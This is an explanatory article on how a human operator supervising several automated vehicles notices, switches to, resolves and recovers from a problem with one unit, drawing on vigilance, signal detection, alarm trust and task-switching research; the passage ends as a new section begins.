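# Task-switching costs and situation awareness recovery when one operator supervises many units

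## What happens when one unit in a supervised fleet needs help

In supervisory control, a person monitors automated machines and steps in when needed, instead of steering them continuously. The machines may be drones, ground robots, ships, chemical plants or driverless vehicles. In *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, a workshop report for the US National Research Council, Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) trace the name to a comparison with managing people. A manager gives general directions, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary. In supervisory control, a computer takes the place of the staff. The supervisor repeats five steps: planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening when necessary, and learning from the result to plan better next time.

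One person can supervise several machines because each needs attention only now and then. An operator's span is the number of units (single drones, robots or vehicles) assigned to them at one time. Labour cost per unit falls as the span rises, since one wage covers more units. But a unit that needs help is likely to wait longer for it, because the operator is more often busy with other units.

Sheridan and Hennessy recognized in 1984 that a supervisor of a complex, partly autonomous system cannot be aware of everything happening in it at once. How much this limit matters depends on what happens, second by second, when something goes wrong.

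### Six vehicles and one set of roadworks

Suppose an operator in a control room supervises six self-driving delivery vehicles, each shown as a marker on a town map. At ten o'clock, vehicle 4 turns into a street where a repair crew put out cones that morning. The roadworks are not on the vehicle's map, and it stops.

An automated vehicle could realistically need help at roadworks. Colley, Westhauser and colleagues (2025) built a driving simulation around them in *Introducing ROADS*, because a work site can be too complex for the vehicle or can lie outside what the law allows it to do. Such a site is outside the vehicle's operational design domain, the conditions under which it can drive itself. In the simulation, other traffic may not overtake within the roadworks, so a vehicle that waits too long for instructions causes a traffic jam in its lane.

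The operator, meanwhile, is helping vehicle 2 with a drop-off address. The clock times below are illustrative, but the order of events is general:

- 10:00:00. The trouble starts: vehicle 4 stops.
- 10:00:20. The operator notices that its marker has turned amber.
- 10:00:35. The operator finishes with vehicle 2 and opens vehicle 4's cameras.
- 10:01:05. The operator understands the problem. The cones lead around a trench and through the opposite lane, across a solid line that the vehicle's rules forbid it to cross.
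- 10:01:45. The problem is over: the operator has drawn a path, and the vehicle has followed it past the last cone.
- 10:02:30. The operator has checked the other five vehicles and again knows where each one is and what it is about to do.

Between these six moments lie five delays, and a different piece of psychology bears on each.

| Interval | Length here | Name of the delay | Concepts that describe it |
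|---|---|---|---|
| Trouble starts, operator notices | 20 s | Noticing delay | Vigilance decrement |
| Operator notices, opens the unit | 15 s | Switching delay | Switch cost, attentional tunneling, queueing |
| Operator opens the unit, understands it | 30 s | Reorientation time | Building situation awareness of one unit |
| Operator understands, problem is over | 40 s | Solving time | Decision-making, ease of the controls |
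| Problem is over, operator has caught up | 45 s | Recovery time | Resumption lag, situation awareness recovery |

The noticing delay tends to grow during a long, quiet watch, because people detect rare signals less reliably or more slowly over time (the vigilance decrement). The switching delay has several possible causes. Vehicle 2 may need those fifteen seconds, or the operator may be staying with it longer than the expected consequences of neglecting the other vehicles justify (attentional tunneling). Changing tasks also carries a switch cost, which is the extra time or error compared with continuing the same task. Some of that cost probably falls after the operator has opened vehicle 4, so switching and reorienting are less clearly separated in the operator's mind than in a computer log.

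How long an operator takes to solve the problem depends heavily on the tools. Colley and colleagues gave their operators three ways to guide a vehicle through the cones: dragging a continuous path with the mouse, placing separate points for the vehicle to connect, or choosing among paths that the system offered. In each case the vehicle handled speed and collision avoidance. If the operator then closes the street on the fleet's shared map so that the other five vehicles avoid it, this is the learning step of the supervisory cycle.

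The last delay is the easiest to forget because it comes after vehicle 4 is moving again. It includes the resumption lag, which is the time until the operator's first action on the interrupted task. The operator may resume work on vehicle 2 before being up to date on all five vehicles. Rebuilding awareness that has decayed or gone out of date is called situation awareness recovery.

### The vehicle's clock and the operator's clock

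Engineers who study fleets usually divide the same stretch of time differently. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, a paper on unmanned aerial vehicles, start from the performance of the vehicle. Neglect time is how long a unit can be left alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator must attend to it to bring it back up, including the time to work out what is wrong. The time a unit in need spends unattended is wait time. For vehicle 4, wait time runs from 10:00:00 to 10:00:35 and interaction time from there to 10:01:45, which makes 35 seconds of one and 70 of the other. (Neglect time and interaction time together give fan-out, an estimate of how many units one operator can handle.)

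Neglect time can end suddenly, as when Vehicle 4 stopped, or gradually. Cummings and Mitchell compare a sudden event, such as losing an engine, with slow degradation, such as a navigation system that drifts until the aircraft is too far off course. With a slow drift, the trouble counts as starting only when the drift crosses a threshold somebody has set, so the noticing delay depends on that threshold.

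A unit may wait unattended because the operator has not realised that it needs help, or because the operator knows but is busy. Suppose vehicle 6 stops at 10:00:50, while the operator is studying vehicle 4's cameras. Even if the operator notices at once, they cannot open vehicle 6 until 10:01:45 at the earliest, so it waits at least 55 seconds. If the operator catches up on the rest of the fleet first, it waits 100 seconds, and a faster alarm would not shorten either wait.

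The operator stays occupied after the vehicle no longer needs help. Vehicle 4 stood still or crept through the cones for 105 seconds. The operator spent 115 seconds on the episode, counting from the opening of the vehicle's cameras, and the last 45 of those went to catching up after the vehicle had left the roadworks. This time affects utilization, the share of working time in which the operator is occupied with a task. If each of the six vehicles has one such stop an hour, interaction takes seven minutes of the hour, a utilization of about 12 percent. Including the catching up raises the total to eleven and a half minutes, or about 19 percent. Cummings and Mitchell count perception and thought as well as action in utilization, so the larger figure fits their definition better. A control centre that logs only the time with a vehicle open would record about 12 percent.

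### What the operator has to know

Reorientation and recovery both consist of building situation awareness, which means perceiving what matters in a situation, understanding it, and predicting what comes next. These are the three levels of a model that the human factors researcher Mica Endsley published in 1995.

At level 1, perception, the operator sees the cones, the trench, the solid line and a van pulling up behind vehicle 4. At level 2, comprehension, the operator understands that the cones mark a diversion and that the vehicle has stopped because of the line, not a fault. At level 3, projection, the operator predicts that the queue behind the vehicle will reach the junction within a minute, and that the opposite lane will stay clear long enough for the vehicle to get through. An operator can reach one level without the next; for example, one who sees every cone but mistakes the stop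 for a sensor failure will send a mechanic.

A fleet makes this harder because the operator has to keep track of more than one situation. Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini (2010), in *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles*, a review for the US Army Research Laboratory, hold that the supervisor needs adequate awareness of the overall task environment as well as of each vehicle. These compete for the operator's attention. While the operator looks through vehicle 4's cameras, their knowledge of the other vehicles goes out of date. At 10:01:45 the operator may still picture vehicle 1 on the ring road, although it reached a locked depot gate half a minute earlier. An outdated picture can do more harm than no picture, because nothing in it prompts the operator to check.

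Moens, Lydon and colleagues (2026) examined fourteen earlier reviews in *Measuring Situation Awareness* and found that the model is still the most influential account but has faced long-standing objections. Some critics regard situation awareness as merely a label for various mental processes. Others argue that three separate levels oversimplify processes that run together. One rival account describes a cycle in which people's expectations guide what they look for, and they revise those expectations based on what they find. On that view, an operator who expects a breakdown will look for fault codes before looking at the road.

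The objection means that "understands it" in the timeline marks a convenient point in a longer process. The operator's understanding of the street grew in steps before 10:01:05 and very likely kept growing after the first command. Researchers who report a reorientation time have had to decide how much understanding counts as enough.

### How researchers measure awareness

Computer logs record three of the six moments: when the vehicle stops, when the operator opens it on screen, and when it clears the cones. The other three, noticing, understanding and catching up, happen in the operator's head, so researchers have to infer them.

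One way to measure situation awareness is to freeze the simulation at a moment the operator cannot predict and ask about its current state, such as which vehicles are moving, why vehicle 4 has stopped and which one will arrive next. Researchers then compare the answers with the true state. The best-known version is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which usually blanks the screens during the questions. Its questions can address all three levels of situation awareness, and Moens and colleagues find more evidence for its validity than for that of any other tool. It suits simulators far better than live operations, because researchers cannot freeze a real street. The reviews also disagree about whether the freeze changes the behaviour under study, which is a particular concern for research on interruptions.

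A related method, the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), leaves the task running and the displays visible. The operator answers one question at a time, and researchers record both accuracy and response time. A quick, correct answer suggests that the operator already knew the answer or knew where to look. But the operator may put a question off until a quieter moment, so researchers can fail to measure the busiest seconds. Moens and colleagues also note that the scores are correlated with workload.

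Eye tracking measures situation awareness without asking the operator questions. A camera continuously records where the operator looks, and the first glance at an amber marker gives a usable estimate of when the operator first noticed it. The method mainly captures level 1 (perception), because a person can look straight at the cones and misunderstand them. Eye movements also change with workload.

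Response times to events are the simplest measure and need no extra equipment. Researchers may take the first correct command to a vehicle as the sign that the operator has understood the situation. This tends to overestimate the time to understanding, because the command also takes some planning and mouse work, though it can underestimate it if the operator guesses correctly. Moens and colleagues warn against treating performance as a direct measure of awareness, because other things affect performance too. Two experiments that both report a "time to regain awareness" may therefore have measured different things.

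### Watching every unit, or waiting for a request

In the example, the operator had a map to watch and a marker that changed colour. Real control rooms rely more on either the operator's monitoring or automatic alerts, and the lengths of the delays depend on which.

In continuous monitoring, the operator watches every unit and is responsible for spotting trouble. In request-driven work, the operator does something else, or helps other units, until a unit calls for help. The terms for road vehicles are still unsettled. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) compares the competing vocabularies and quotes the standards body SAE International, which defines remote assistance as "event-driven", meaning that a person supplies information or advice when the automated system meets a situation it cannot manage. Remote driving, in which the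 person steers and brakes in real time, is a separate category. Remote monitoring is the observation before or during either. *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving* (2025) likewise distinguishes an observer who follows the vehicle's behaviour in real time from an assistant who intervenes only in exceptional cases, such as roadworks.

A request cuts the noticing delay, often to the time it takes to hear a tone. Under continuous monitoring that delay can be long, and it varies with how tired the operator is and how many other markers need watching. Reorientation should be faster under monitoring, because an operator who has followed vehicle 4 all morning knows its route and load, while one who answers a call starts without that knowledge. It is unclear how far this advantage holds for a large fleet, and *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads*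 (2025) leaves open whether the awareness gained by monitoring a whole fleet is sufficient for intervening. Recovery time also differs, because an operator who has handled a request and has no duty to watch the other five vehicles has little to catch up on except the queue of further requests.

Many systems mix the two, and the automation's rules determine how. Chen and colleagues describe management by consent, in which the automation needs the operator's approval before it acts, and management by exception, in which it acts unless the operator overrules it. Under management by consent, vehicle 4 would propose a path around the trench and wait for approval. Under management by exception, it would set off after a fixed interval, and an operator busy with vehicle 2 would have only that long to notice a bad plan.

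Requests also depend on the vehicle detecting that something is wrong. Vehicle 4 stopped and its marker turned amber because its software registered an obstacle. If it had misread the cones and driven into a closed yard, it would have sent no request, and the noticing delay would have lasted until the operator happened to look at the map or somebody in the yard telephoned.

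## Noticing that a unit is in trouble

The operator took twenty seconds to notice that vehicle 4's marker had turned amber. Late in a quiet shift, the delay could be much longer because of the vigilance decrement, the decline in people's ability to detect signals the longer they keep watch. Psychologists have studied this decline since the Second World War and still disagree about what causes it.

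### Mackworth's clock

British aircrews who hunted German submarines over the Bay of Biscay spent long flights watching radar screens for small blips. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National Academies chapter on tank crews and similar teams, reports that these aircrews missed more blips the longer they watched, although they were well trained and had good reason to care. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why.

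Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* describes a test Mackworth built that was simple enough to run for hours. A six-inch pointer moved around a plain white face, one step every second. It skipped a step 12 times in 20 minutes, so about one movement in a hundred was a signal that the participant had to report.

Accuracy fell by about 10 percent after half an hour and then declined more slowly for the rest of the two-hour session. A half-hour break after the first half-hour restored it completely. Some participants also had to listen for a telephone. It rang once, after an hour, with a message urging them to try harder, and their detections rose sharply after the call. Others also watched a second display, on which an aircraft entered a supposed danger zone. Mackworth told them to expect more signals there, but this made no difference.

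Later experiments found the same decline with many other tasks. It is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it comes in the first 15. If these laboratory results hold in control rooms, most of the decline comes early in a shift.

A fleet operator has several things to watch, and older evidence conflicts on whether performance declines over time in such tasks. In one experiment from the 1960s, people monitored three displays, and their performance began to decline from the first signal. In others from the same decade, people monitored 6 to 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline, but they missed many signals throughout.

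Mackworth's clock also differs from a control room in how long the signal lasts. His signal was over in a moment, so a participant who was not attending missed it for good. Vehicle 4 stays where it is with its marker lit, and the operator will probably see it eventually. A miss in the laboratory would often be a delay in a control room, and would add to the vehicle's wait time. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a historical review from Dalhousie University, describes a 1958 experiment that measured delays. Responses slowed over a watch of 40 to 50 minutes and quickened after an interruption. A 1966 survey of such work concluded that slower responses and missed signals reflect the same underlying change.

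### Three ways to miss a stuck vehicle

An operator who notices fewer stuck vehicles may have become worse at recognising them, may want more evidence before acting, or may not have been attending. Signal detection theory separates the first two possibilities.

Suppose the map shows only whether each vehicle is moving. Vehicles stop all day at lights and crossings, and for the first few seconds a stuck vehicle looks much like a waiting one. In the theory, the operator's impression of how abnormal a stop is is represented by a number that varies randomly from stop to stop but is higher, on average, for stuck vehicles. The operator opens the vehicle's cameras whenever the number exceeds a cutoff, called the response criterion.

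Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. Researchers estimate it from the hit rate H (the proportion of stuck vehicles that the operator opens) and the false alarm rate F (the proportion of harmless stops that the operator opens). The formula is d′ = z(H) − z(F), where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. At the start of the watch, the operator in this invented example opens 84 percent of the stuck vehicles and 2.3 percent of the harmless stops. The z values are 1 and −2, so d′ is 3.

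An hour later the operator opens only 69 percent of the stuck vehicles. The table gives three possible causes.

| What has changed | Stuck vehicles opened, per 100 | Harmless stops opened, per 1,000 | d′ from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (start of watch) | 84 | 23 | 3.0 |
| Criterion is more cautious | 69 | 6 | 3.0 |
| Sensitivity is lower | 69 | 23 | 2.5 |
| Attention lapses during 18 percent of stops | 69 | 19 | 2.6 |

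The last three rows have the same hit rate and differ only in false alarms. The operator in the last row is as sensitive as ever when looking at the map, but the formula gives a lower d′ because it doesn't account for time spent looking elsewhere. Lapses can therefore be mistaken for a loss of sensitivity.

The causes need different remedies. A cautious operator might need to hear how often vehicles actually get stuck, or how serious it is to miss one. An operator whose attention lapses needs something to bring it back to the map. Clearer markers would help an operator whose sensitivity has fallen.

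For decades researchers disagreed about which cause mattered most. By 1977 a survey of the experiments had concluded that people nearly always become more cautious as a watch goes on, but lose sensitivity only in some tasks. A 1995 meta-analysis of 42 studies then found lower sensitivity in most of its 138 conditions, especially in some tasks that present events quickly.

Thomson, Besner and Smilek challenged that conclusion in 2016. Many vigilance tasks are so easy that participants make almost no false alarms from the start. If participants then grow more cautious, hits fall but false alarms can barely fall, so the formula gives a loss of sensitivity. To test this, the researchers asked people to watch a stream of words for the names of four-legged animals. One group's stream also included lures, the names of animals without four legs, which led to more false alarms. When the researchers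 analysed only the responses to four-legged animals and lures, they found a more cautious criterion and no loss of sensitivity.

Fraulini et al. (2017) replied that the experiment was unsuitable for measuring changes in sensitivity and bias. *The vigilance decrement* agrees with these critics that the 2016 paper overlooks much of the earlier literature. But it also reports a problem with A′, a popular alternative to d′. In simulations, A′ falls when people merely become more cautious.

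### Fitting the whole curve

Varying how obvious the signal is separates the causes better. Researchers plot how often people answer "yes" against the strength of the signal, which gives an S-shaped psychometric curve. According to Gyles, Yamani and McCarley in *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, greater caution moves the curve sideways, and lower sensitivity makes it less steep. Lapses lower the top, because a person who is not attending misses even the most obvious signal. The bottom of the curve shows how often people guess "yes".

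McCarley and Yamani (2021), in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, compared the first and last parts of a visual watch in 99 young adults. By the last part, participants were more cautious, less sensitive and more prone to lapses. Later studies gave less support for the loss of sensitivity. An online replication, *A hierarchical Bayesian analysis of psychometric curve changes in a vigilance task* (2021), found decisive evidence for lapses but only very weak evidence for lower sensitivity. Román-Caballero, Martín-Arévalo and Lupiáñez (2022), in *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate*, applied the same method to existing data from 553 people and found that an apparent fall in sensitivity was actually a rise in lapses. Inman, Sato and colleagues (2023), in a preregistered replication, *Bias and Lapses Control Vigilance Decrement but Not Sensitivity, Again*,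 also attributed most of the decline to caution and lapses.

The most direct test is *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement*, in which 356 participants watched pairs of small marks on a flickering background, at 40 pairs a minute, and reported any pair whose marks were too far apart. The researchers chose the fast pace and visual noise because these should make sensitivity fall, but they found decisive evidence that it did not. Participants became more cautious, lapsed more often and, when guessing, said "yes" less often. The researchers also reanalysed an earlier study and traced its apparent loss of sensitivity to a poorly specified statistical model.

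All of these tasks depend on fine visual judgments, whereas a fleet operator also reads numbers such as battery levels and arrival times. Gyles and colleagues tested a task closer to this, in which participants saw four three-digit readings for a second and a half and judged whether their average was high enough to count as a signal. Participants had more lapses in the last four minutes than in the first four, but they also became slightly more precise when they were attending. These changes partly offset each other, and overall performance hardly changed.

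### Why attention fails

According to resource depletion theory, which the psychologist Joel Warm and colleagues developed, watching for rare signals is hard work that uses up a limited mental capacity faster than the brain can restore it. People do rate vigilance tasks as demanding, and they finish them more distressed than they began. They also tend to do worse when events come faster or in unpredictable places, as the theory predicts.

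Underload theories hold that the task offers so little stimulation that people stop engaging with it, respond mindlessly or think about something else. On this account, giving the operator more to do should help.

According to a third account, resource control theory, capacity stays constant but control over it weakens. Attention drifts towards a person's own thoughts, partly by choice. This would explain why people can find a dull task tiring and still daydream through it.

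The curve-fitting results count against depletion, at least as the main cause. If people had less capacity, they should find signals harder to distinguish even while attending, but this did not happen in the largest direct test. More frequent lapses fit underload and resource control about equally well. Mackworth's telephone call is also evidence against depletion, since a message to try harder should not restore depleted capacity. The restorative effect of a half-hour break does little to distinguish the three accounts, because all of them allow for it.

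Changing expectations, rather than fatigue, may explain much of the growing caution. People arrive expecting more signals than they get, often because the practice session contained more, and they adjust their responses towards the true rate. A 1978 analysis of 30 published studies found strong support for this explanation. The adjustment is reasonable if a miss and a false alarm are about equally harmful, but in a control room they seldom are. Opening the cameras of a vehicle that is only waiting at a red light wastes a few seconds, while missing a stuck vehicle may leave a lane blocked.

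*The vigilance decrement* suggests that no single explanation will cover all the findings, and that several causes probably operate at once in proportions that depend on the task. That seems right for fleets too, where an operator may be overloaded at one point in a shift and bored a few hours later.

### Is the laboratory to blame?

The psychologist Peter Hancock argued in 2013 that the experiments partly cause the decline. Typical laboratory displays are boring, and participants have no say over what they do. Real operators may have more control, and they often get breaks. If Hancock is right, the figures from clock tests exaggerate the problem in control rooms.

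Some evidence supports this. Wohleber et al. (2019) describe two earlier experiments with simulated drones. In one, people who only had to detect threat warnings got worse at it over about half an hour. In the other, participants could destroy each threat they found by using the mouse, and the decline disappeared. Hancock and others have also reported steady detection in a task that moved the observer through a realistic three-dimensional scene.

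Warm and colleagues had already taken a different view in 1996. They argued that more automation leaves the operator with less to do except watch, which makes a decline in vigilance more likely however good the display is. The problem first appeared among wartime aircrews, and Mackworth later studied it in the laboratory.

A 2019 experiment at Texas Tech University used simulated driving as a harder test of Hancock's view. Sixty licensed drivers, with an average age of about twenty, sat for forty minutes in a simulated car that steered itself along a straight, foggy country road. Every two or four seconds they passed a car at a junction and could see it for a third of a second. About one in nineteen of these cars stuck out 38 centimetres into the driver's lane. The automation could not detect this, so the driver had to press a button when it happened.

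Drivers' hazard detections fell after the first ten minutes and then levelled off. Detections fell by 20 percent over the drive when cars came every two seconds on an unpredictable side, and by 6 percent when they came every four seconds on alternating sides. The researchers concluded that monitoring had overloaded the drivers, but the difference between the two declines was not statistically significant.

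The drivers also made fewer false alarms as the drive went on. Ten percent of the cars in the practice drive had been dangerous, about twice the later rate, so part of the decline may be the adjustment of expectations described above. The researchers accepted that this could explain the greater caution but not the loss of sensitivity they also found. However, they measured sensitivity with A′, which greater caution alone can lower. The explanation fits their earlier study, from 2018, less well, because detections there became fewer and slower while false alarms stayed level.

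These results show that the decline still occurs with a moving road scene. They are less useful for estimating its size on a real road, where a driver does not have to judge fifteen or thirty parked cars a minute.

Wohleber et al. studied a task closer to fleet supervision. They had 131 psychology students supervise four simulated drones for two hours, with about two tasks a minute across the whole simulation. The drones flew their own routes and sent back images. In the harder task, students had 20 seconds to check whether an automated aid had correctly picked out enemy tanks, which differed only slightly from friendly ones. In the easier task, they had 30 seconds to check the aid's count of green diamonds on a map.

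Accuracy on the tank task declined over the two hours, even though the job was varied and involved several machines. The decline was greater for students whose aid was right 60 percent of the time than for those whose aid was right 87 percent of the time. But the students were checking images the system showed them, and an operator who must spot trouble without a prompt could do better or worse.

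### Four hours with almost nothing to do

Operators of highly automated fleets may have far fewer than two tasks a minute. According to MIT News, drone operators can work shifts of up to 12 hours and spend most of that time waiting, for example for somebody to enter or leave a house.

*Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues, 2013) describes a simulation of this kind of work in four-hour sessions. Several unmanned vehicles searched for targets, tracked them and destroyed hostile ones. An automated planner scheduled the vehicles, sometimes imperfectly, and the operator had to give input only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control* (Hart, 2010), a master's thesis that Cummings supervised, appears to describe the same experiment.

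Participants spent almost half of their time distracted. Their directed attention, meaning attention to the task alone, declined over the four hours. But their reaction times to system-generated events generally fell, whereas a vigilance decrement would predict a rise. This may be because people can notice a prompted event without watching continuously.

The best performer gave the task full or divided attention for most of the session. The runner-up scored only 1 percent lower despite being distracted for almost a third of the time. This participant looked away and came back at regular intervals, often enough to help the automation when needed. Four of the top five were distracted for more than a third of the session.

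Cummings and colleagues conclude that operators can manage distraction by switching attention efficiently. The evidence for this strategy comes largely from one person, so it is promising but not established. Across the whole group, Hart found that participants with more directed attention performed better, most clearly at tracking targets.

The participants also did well more than the task demanded, drifting towards a similar utilization whether it required input every 10 minutes or every 30. The extra activity helped them find and destroy targets but interfered with the automation's tracking. Boredom can thus cause trouble by leading operators to look away or to interfere.

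### What an alarm changes

When an alarm sounds or a vehicle requests help, the operator is mostly responding to a sound instead of watching for trouble. The sound also alerts the operator to a marker's colour change, which people easily overlook when they are looking elsewhere.

When software does the watching, its designers face the same choice of criterion, and frequent false alarms are hard to avoid when trouble is rare. Suppose that six vehicles together make 360 harmless stops an hour and get stuck six times. An alarm that catches 95 percent of the stuck vehicles and sounds for 2 percent of the harmless stops classifies about 98 percent of all stops correctly, but about seven of its 13 alarms each hour are false. If the designers lower the criterion to catch 99 percent of the stuck vehicles, with the same sensors and therefore the same sensitivity, the alarm sounds falsely about 31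 times an hour and correctly about six times.

Operators adapt to the alarm errors they experience. Researchers distinguish changes in compliance, which is acting when the alarm sounds, from changes in reliance, which is leaving a unit alone while the alarm is silent. False alarms should weaken compliance, so that the operator finishes the current job before responding or ignores the sound. Missed alarms should weaken reliance. An operator who has once found a stuck vehicle that raised no alarm will go back to checking the map, and other work will suffer.

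Stephen Dixon and Christopher Wickens ran two experiments in 2006 in which 32 and 24 participants, some of them licensed pilots, flew a simulated drone, searched for targets and monitored the drone's systems with the help of an automated alert. When the alert was unreliable, false alarms were associated with poorer handling of system failures, and misses with poorer performance on the other tasks. These results are consistent with the two kinds of error acting separately.

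Compliance and reliance turned out not to be fully separate. In 2007 Dixon, Wickens and Jason McCarley gave 32 students a tracking task and a set of gauges to monitor. An alert prone to misses seemed to reduce only reliance, while one prone to false alarms reduced both and did more harm to overall performance. People who have heard too many false alarms may come to distrust the whole system, even when it is silent.

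In the same year, Wickens and Dixon compared the results of 20 studies to find out how reliable an aid has to be. They found, as Wohleber et al. report, that an aid that was right less than about 70 percent of the time was worse than no aid. The figure is a useful warning, but it is hard to apply to a fleet because its meaning depends on what the percentage counts. For example, the alarm described above is correct for about 98 percent of stops, yet more than half of its alerts are false.

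Trust in an aid can also change during a shift. In the two-hour drone experiment, the students confirmed the aid's recommendation on the tank task less often as time went on. One theory of fatigue predicts the opposite, that tired operators save effort by accepting whatever the automation suggests.

Too much compliance is also a risk, particularly when an alert names the cause of the problem. Chen and colleagues describe a 2008 experiment on a simulated supervisory task in which an automated aid diagnosed faults and was occasionally wrong. About half the participants followed a wrong diagnosis. If vehicle 4's amber marker had been labelled "sensor fault", the operator would have noticed the stop just as quickly but might well have sent a mechanic.

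## The cost of switching from one task to another

The operator opened vehicle 4's cameras fifteen seconds after noticing its amber marker. They may have spent most of that time on vehicle 2. But switching from a drop-off address to a set of roadworks also affects performance, because people respond more slowly and usually make more mistakes just after changing tasks. Psychologists have studied this effect, called the switch cost, since the 1920s, mostly with tasks far simpler than supervising a vehicle.

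In 1927 Arthur Jersild gave people lists of numbers. On some lists they added 6 to every number or subtracted 3 from every number, and on others they alternated between the two. People generally take longer over mixed lists like these. Kiesel, Steinhauser and colleagues explain in their review *Control and Interference in Task Switching* (2010) that keeping two rules in mind throughout a mixed list could slow every answer, so the extra time doesn't prove that the change itself takes time. Researchers call this general slowing a mixing cost. It may affect a fleet operator who deals with addresses, roadworks and locked gates for the whole shift, even when two address queries arrive in a row.

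### Letters, digits and four squares

Rogers and Monsell (1995), in *Costs of a Predictable Switch Between Simple Cognitive Tasks*, isolated the effect of changing tasks. They showed participants a letter and a digit side by side in one quarter of a screen, and moved each new pair one quarter clockwise. Participants judged whether the digit was odd or even when the pair was in the upper quarters, and whether the letter was a vowel or a consonant when it was in the lower quarters. The task therefore changed on every second trial, and participants always knew when it would change.

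Suppose the left key means "odd" or "vowel" and the right key means "even" or "consonant". Four trials from the middle of a session might go like this, with invented response times:

| Position | Pair | Task | Correct key | Type of trial | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | G7 | Digit | Left (odd) | Switch | 820 ms |
| Top right | A4 | Digit | Right (even) | Repeat | 560 ms |
| Bottom right | E3 | Letter | Left (vowel) | Switch | 780 ms |
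| Bottom left | K8 | Letter | Right (consonant) | Repeat | 540 ms |

The switch cost is the mean response time on switch trials minus the mean on repeat trials, which here is 800 − 550 = 250 milliseconds. Researchers do the same subtraction with error rates. Participants have both rules in mind on all four trials, so the subtraction removes the mixing cost.

The first pair, G7, is awkward because the 7 calls for the left key, while the G would call for the right key under the other rule. Rogers and Monsell found that people responded more slowly and had larger switch costs when the pair included a character from the other task. Vehicle 4's screen might cause similar trouble if it shows a delivery address beside the camera picture, because the operator has just been working on an address.

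### Getting ready for the next task

Switch costs fall when people have time to prepare. Rogers and Monsell lengthened the gap between each response and the next stimulus, and the cost shrank as the gap grew to 0.6 seconds. Participants seemed to use the gap to assemble a task set (what to look for, which responses are available, and which response goes with each stimulus).

A longer gap also gives the old task time to fade, which could reduce the switch cost without any preparation. Rogers and Monsell found evidence against this as the main explanation. Longer gaps reduced the cost when the gap stayed the same throughout a block of trials, but not when it varied at random, even though fading should occur in both cases. Later experimenters separated preparation from fading more directly by using a cue to announce each task. They kept the total time since the last response constant and varied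 when the cue appeared within it. Earlier cues often reduced the switch cost, although other experiments suggest that some fading happens too.

Kiesel and colleagues report smaller switch costs when the cue names the task in words than when it is an arbitrary symbol that people have to translate. An operator who sees an amber marker knows only that something is wrong with vehicle 4. If the marker also read "roadworks", the operator could start getting ready while finishing with vehicle 2.

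Preparing for one task may slow performance on a different one. In the experiments in *Does preparation generate the cost of task switching?*, participants sometimes saw a cue but had no task to perform, and a switch cost could still appear on the next trial. An operator who has prepared for vehicle 4 and is then diverted to vehicle 6 might likewise be slower there, despite never having acted on vehicle 4.

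Preparation rarely removes the whole switching cost. Rogers and Monsell's participants still showed a large cost after 1.2 seconds of preparation, though only on the first trial of each new task. Meiran and Chorev found in 2005 that some cost remained even after ten seconds. This residual cost varies considerably. In another 2005 experiment, it was 58 milliseconds after 0.8 seconds of preparation.

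Rogers and Monsell concluded that people can't finish switching to a new task until its stimulus appears. On this view, an operator can recall the rules for roadworks in advance, but can't fully adopt them until the cones are on the screen.

Ritske De Jong proposed in 2000 that people can prepare completely for a switch but often fail to. The average residual cost would then come from a mixture of fully prepared and wholly unprepared trials, and the spread of response times in several experiments fits such a mixture well. Nieuwenhuis and Monsell tested whether more effort would reduce these failures by paying participants for speed and giving them plenty of feedback, but the share of fully prepared trials hardly rose.

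People may also prepare only part of a task. In a 2005 experiment by Lien and colleagues, each task had three rules, such as pressing one key for a triangle and another for a diamond. Even with more than two seconds to prepare, each participant showed no switch cost on one favoured rule per task but large costs on the other two.

### Setting up the new task or shaking off the old one

Rogers and Monsell explain the switch cost as the time a person takes to reconfigure the task set on a switch trial. A repeat trial doesn't require this extra step because the task set is already in place.

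Alan Allport and colleagues argued in 1994 that the switch cost comes from competition between task sets, not from an extra step. The old task set stays active for a while after the person finishes the task. The new one may still be suppressed, because the person had to hold it back while doing the old task. The switch cost is the extra time it takes to settle on one response while the two compete. Allport called this task-set inertia.

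Allport's best evidence was that the switch cost is often larger when people switch to the easier of two tasks. Participants saw colour words printed in coloured ink, and switched between reading the word and naming the ink. The switch cost was larger for reading, even though reading is faster and far more practised. Meuter and Allport found the same pattern in 1999 when people named digits in two languages. The switch cost was larger for going back to the first language than for going into the second. The likely reason is that people must strongly suppress a habit to do something else, and the suppression continues after they switch back.

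The pattern is less dependable than it first seemed. Yeung and Monsell reversed it in 2003 by showing the word slightly after the colour, and concluded that it appears consistently only when the two tasks interfere with each other as much as possible. Inertia alone also doesn't easily explain why an early cue helps even when the old task has had no more time to fade.

Monsell's review *Task switching* (2003) attributes the cost to both processes, and more recent work such as *Exploring the ERP trace of task-set control in the composite design task-switching* treats the two accounts as compatible. This is probably right, although it leaves open how much each process contributes in a given job. For a fleet, it suggests that advance notice will help but some carry-over from the last vehicle will persist.

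How long responses stay slow after a switch depends partly on whether people can predict the switch. When tasks alternate in runs of fixed length, the slowing usually ends after one trial. Kiesel and colleagues report that when the order is random, responses tend to keep getting faster over several repeats of the same task. The random case more closely resembles a control room, because vehicles get stuck at unpredictable times.

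### Commanding robots in a game of capture the flag

Moving from vehicle 2 to vehicle 4 may not count as a task switch. *What are we measuring when we measure task switch costs?* (2024) notes that researchers have no agreed definition of a task switch. In Rogers and Monsell's experiment, every trial showed a new pair of characters in a new place, but half the trials counted as repeats because the rule stayed the same. By that standard, an operator who guides two different vehicles through two sets of roadworks has repeated a task.

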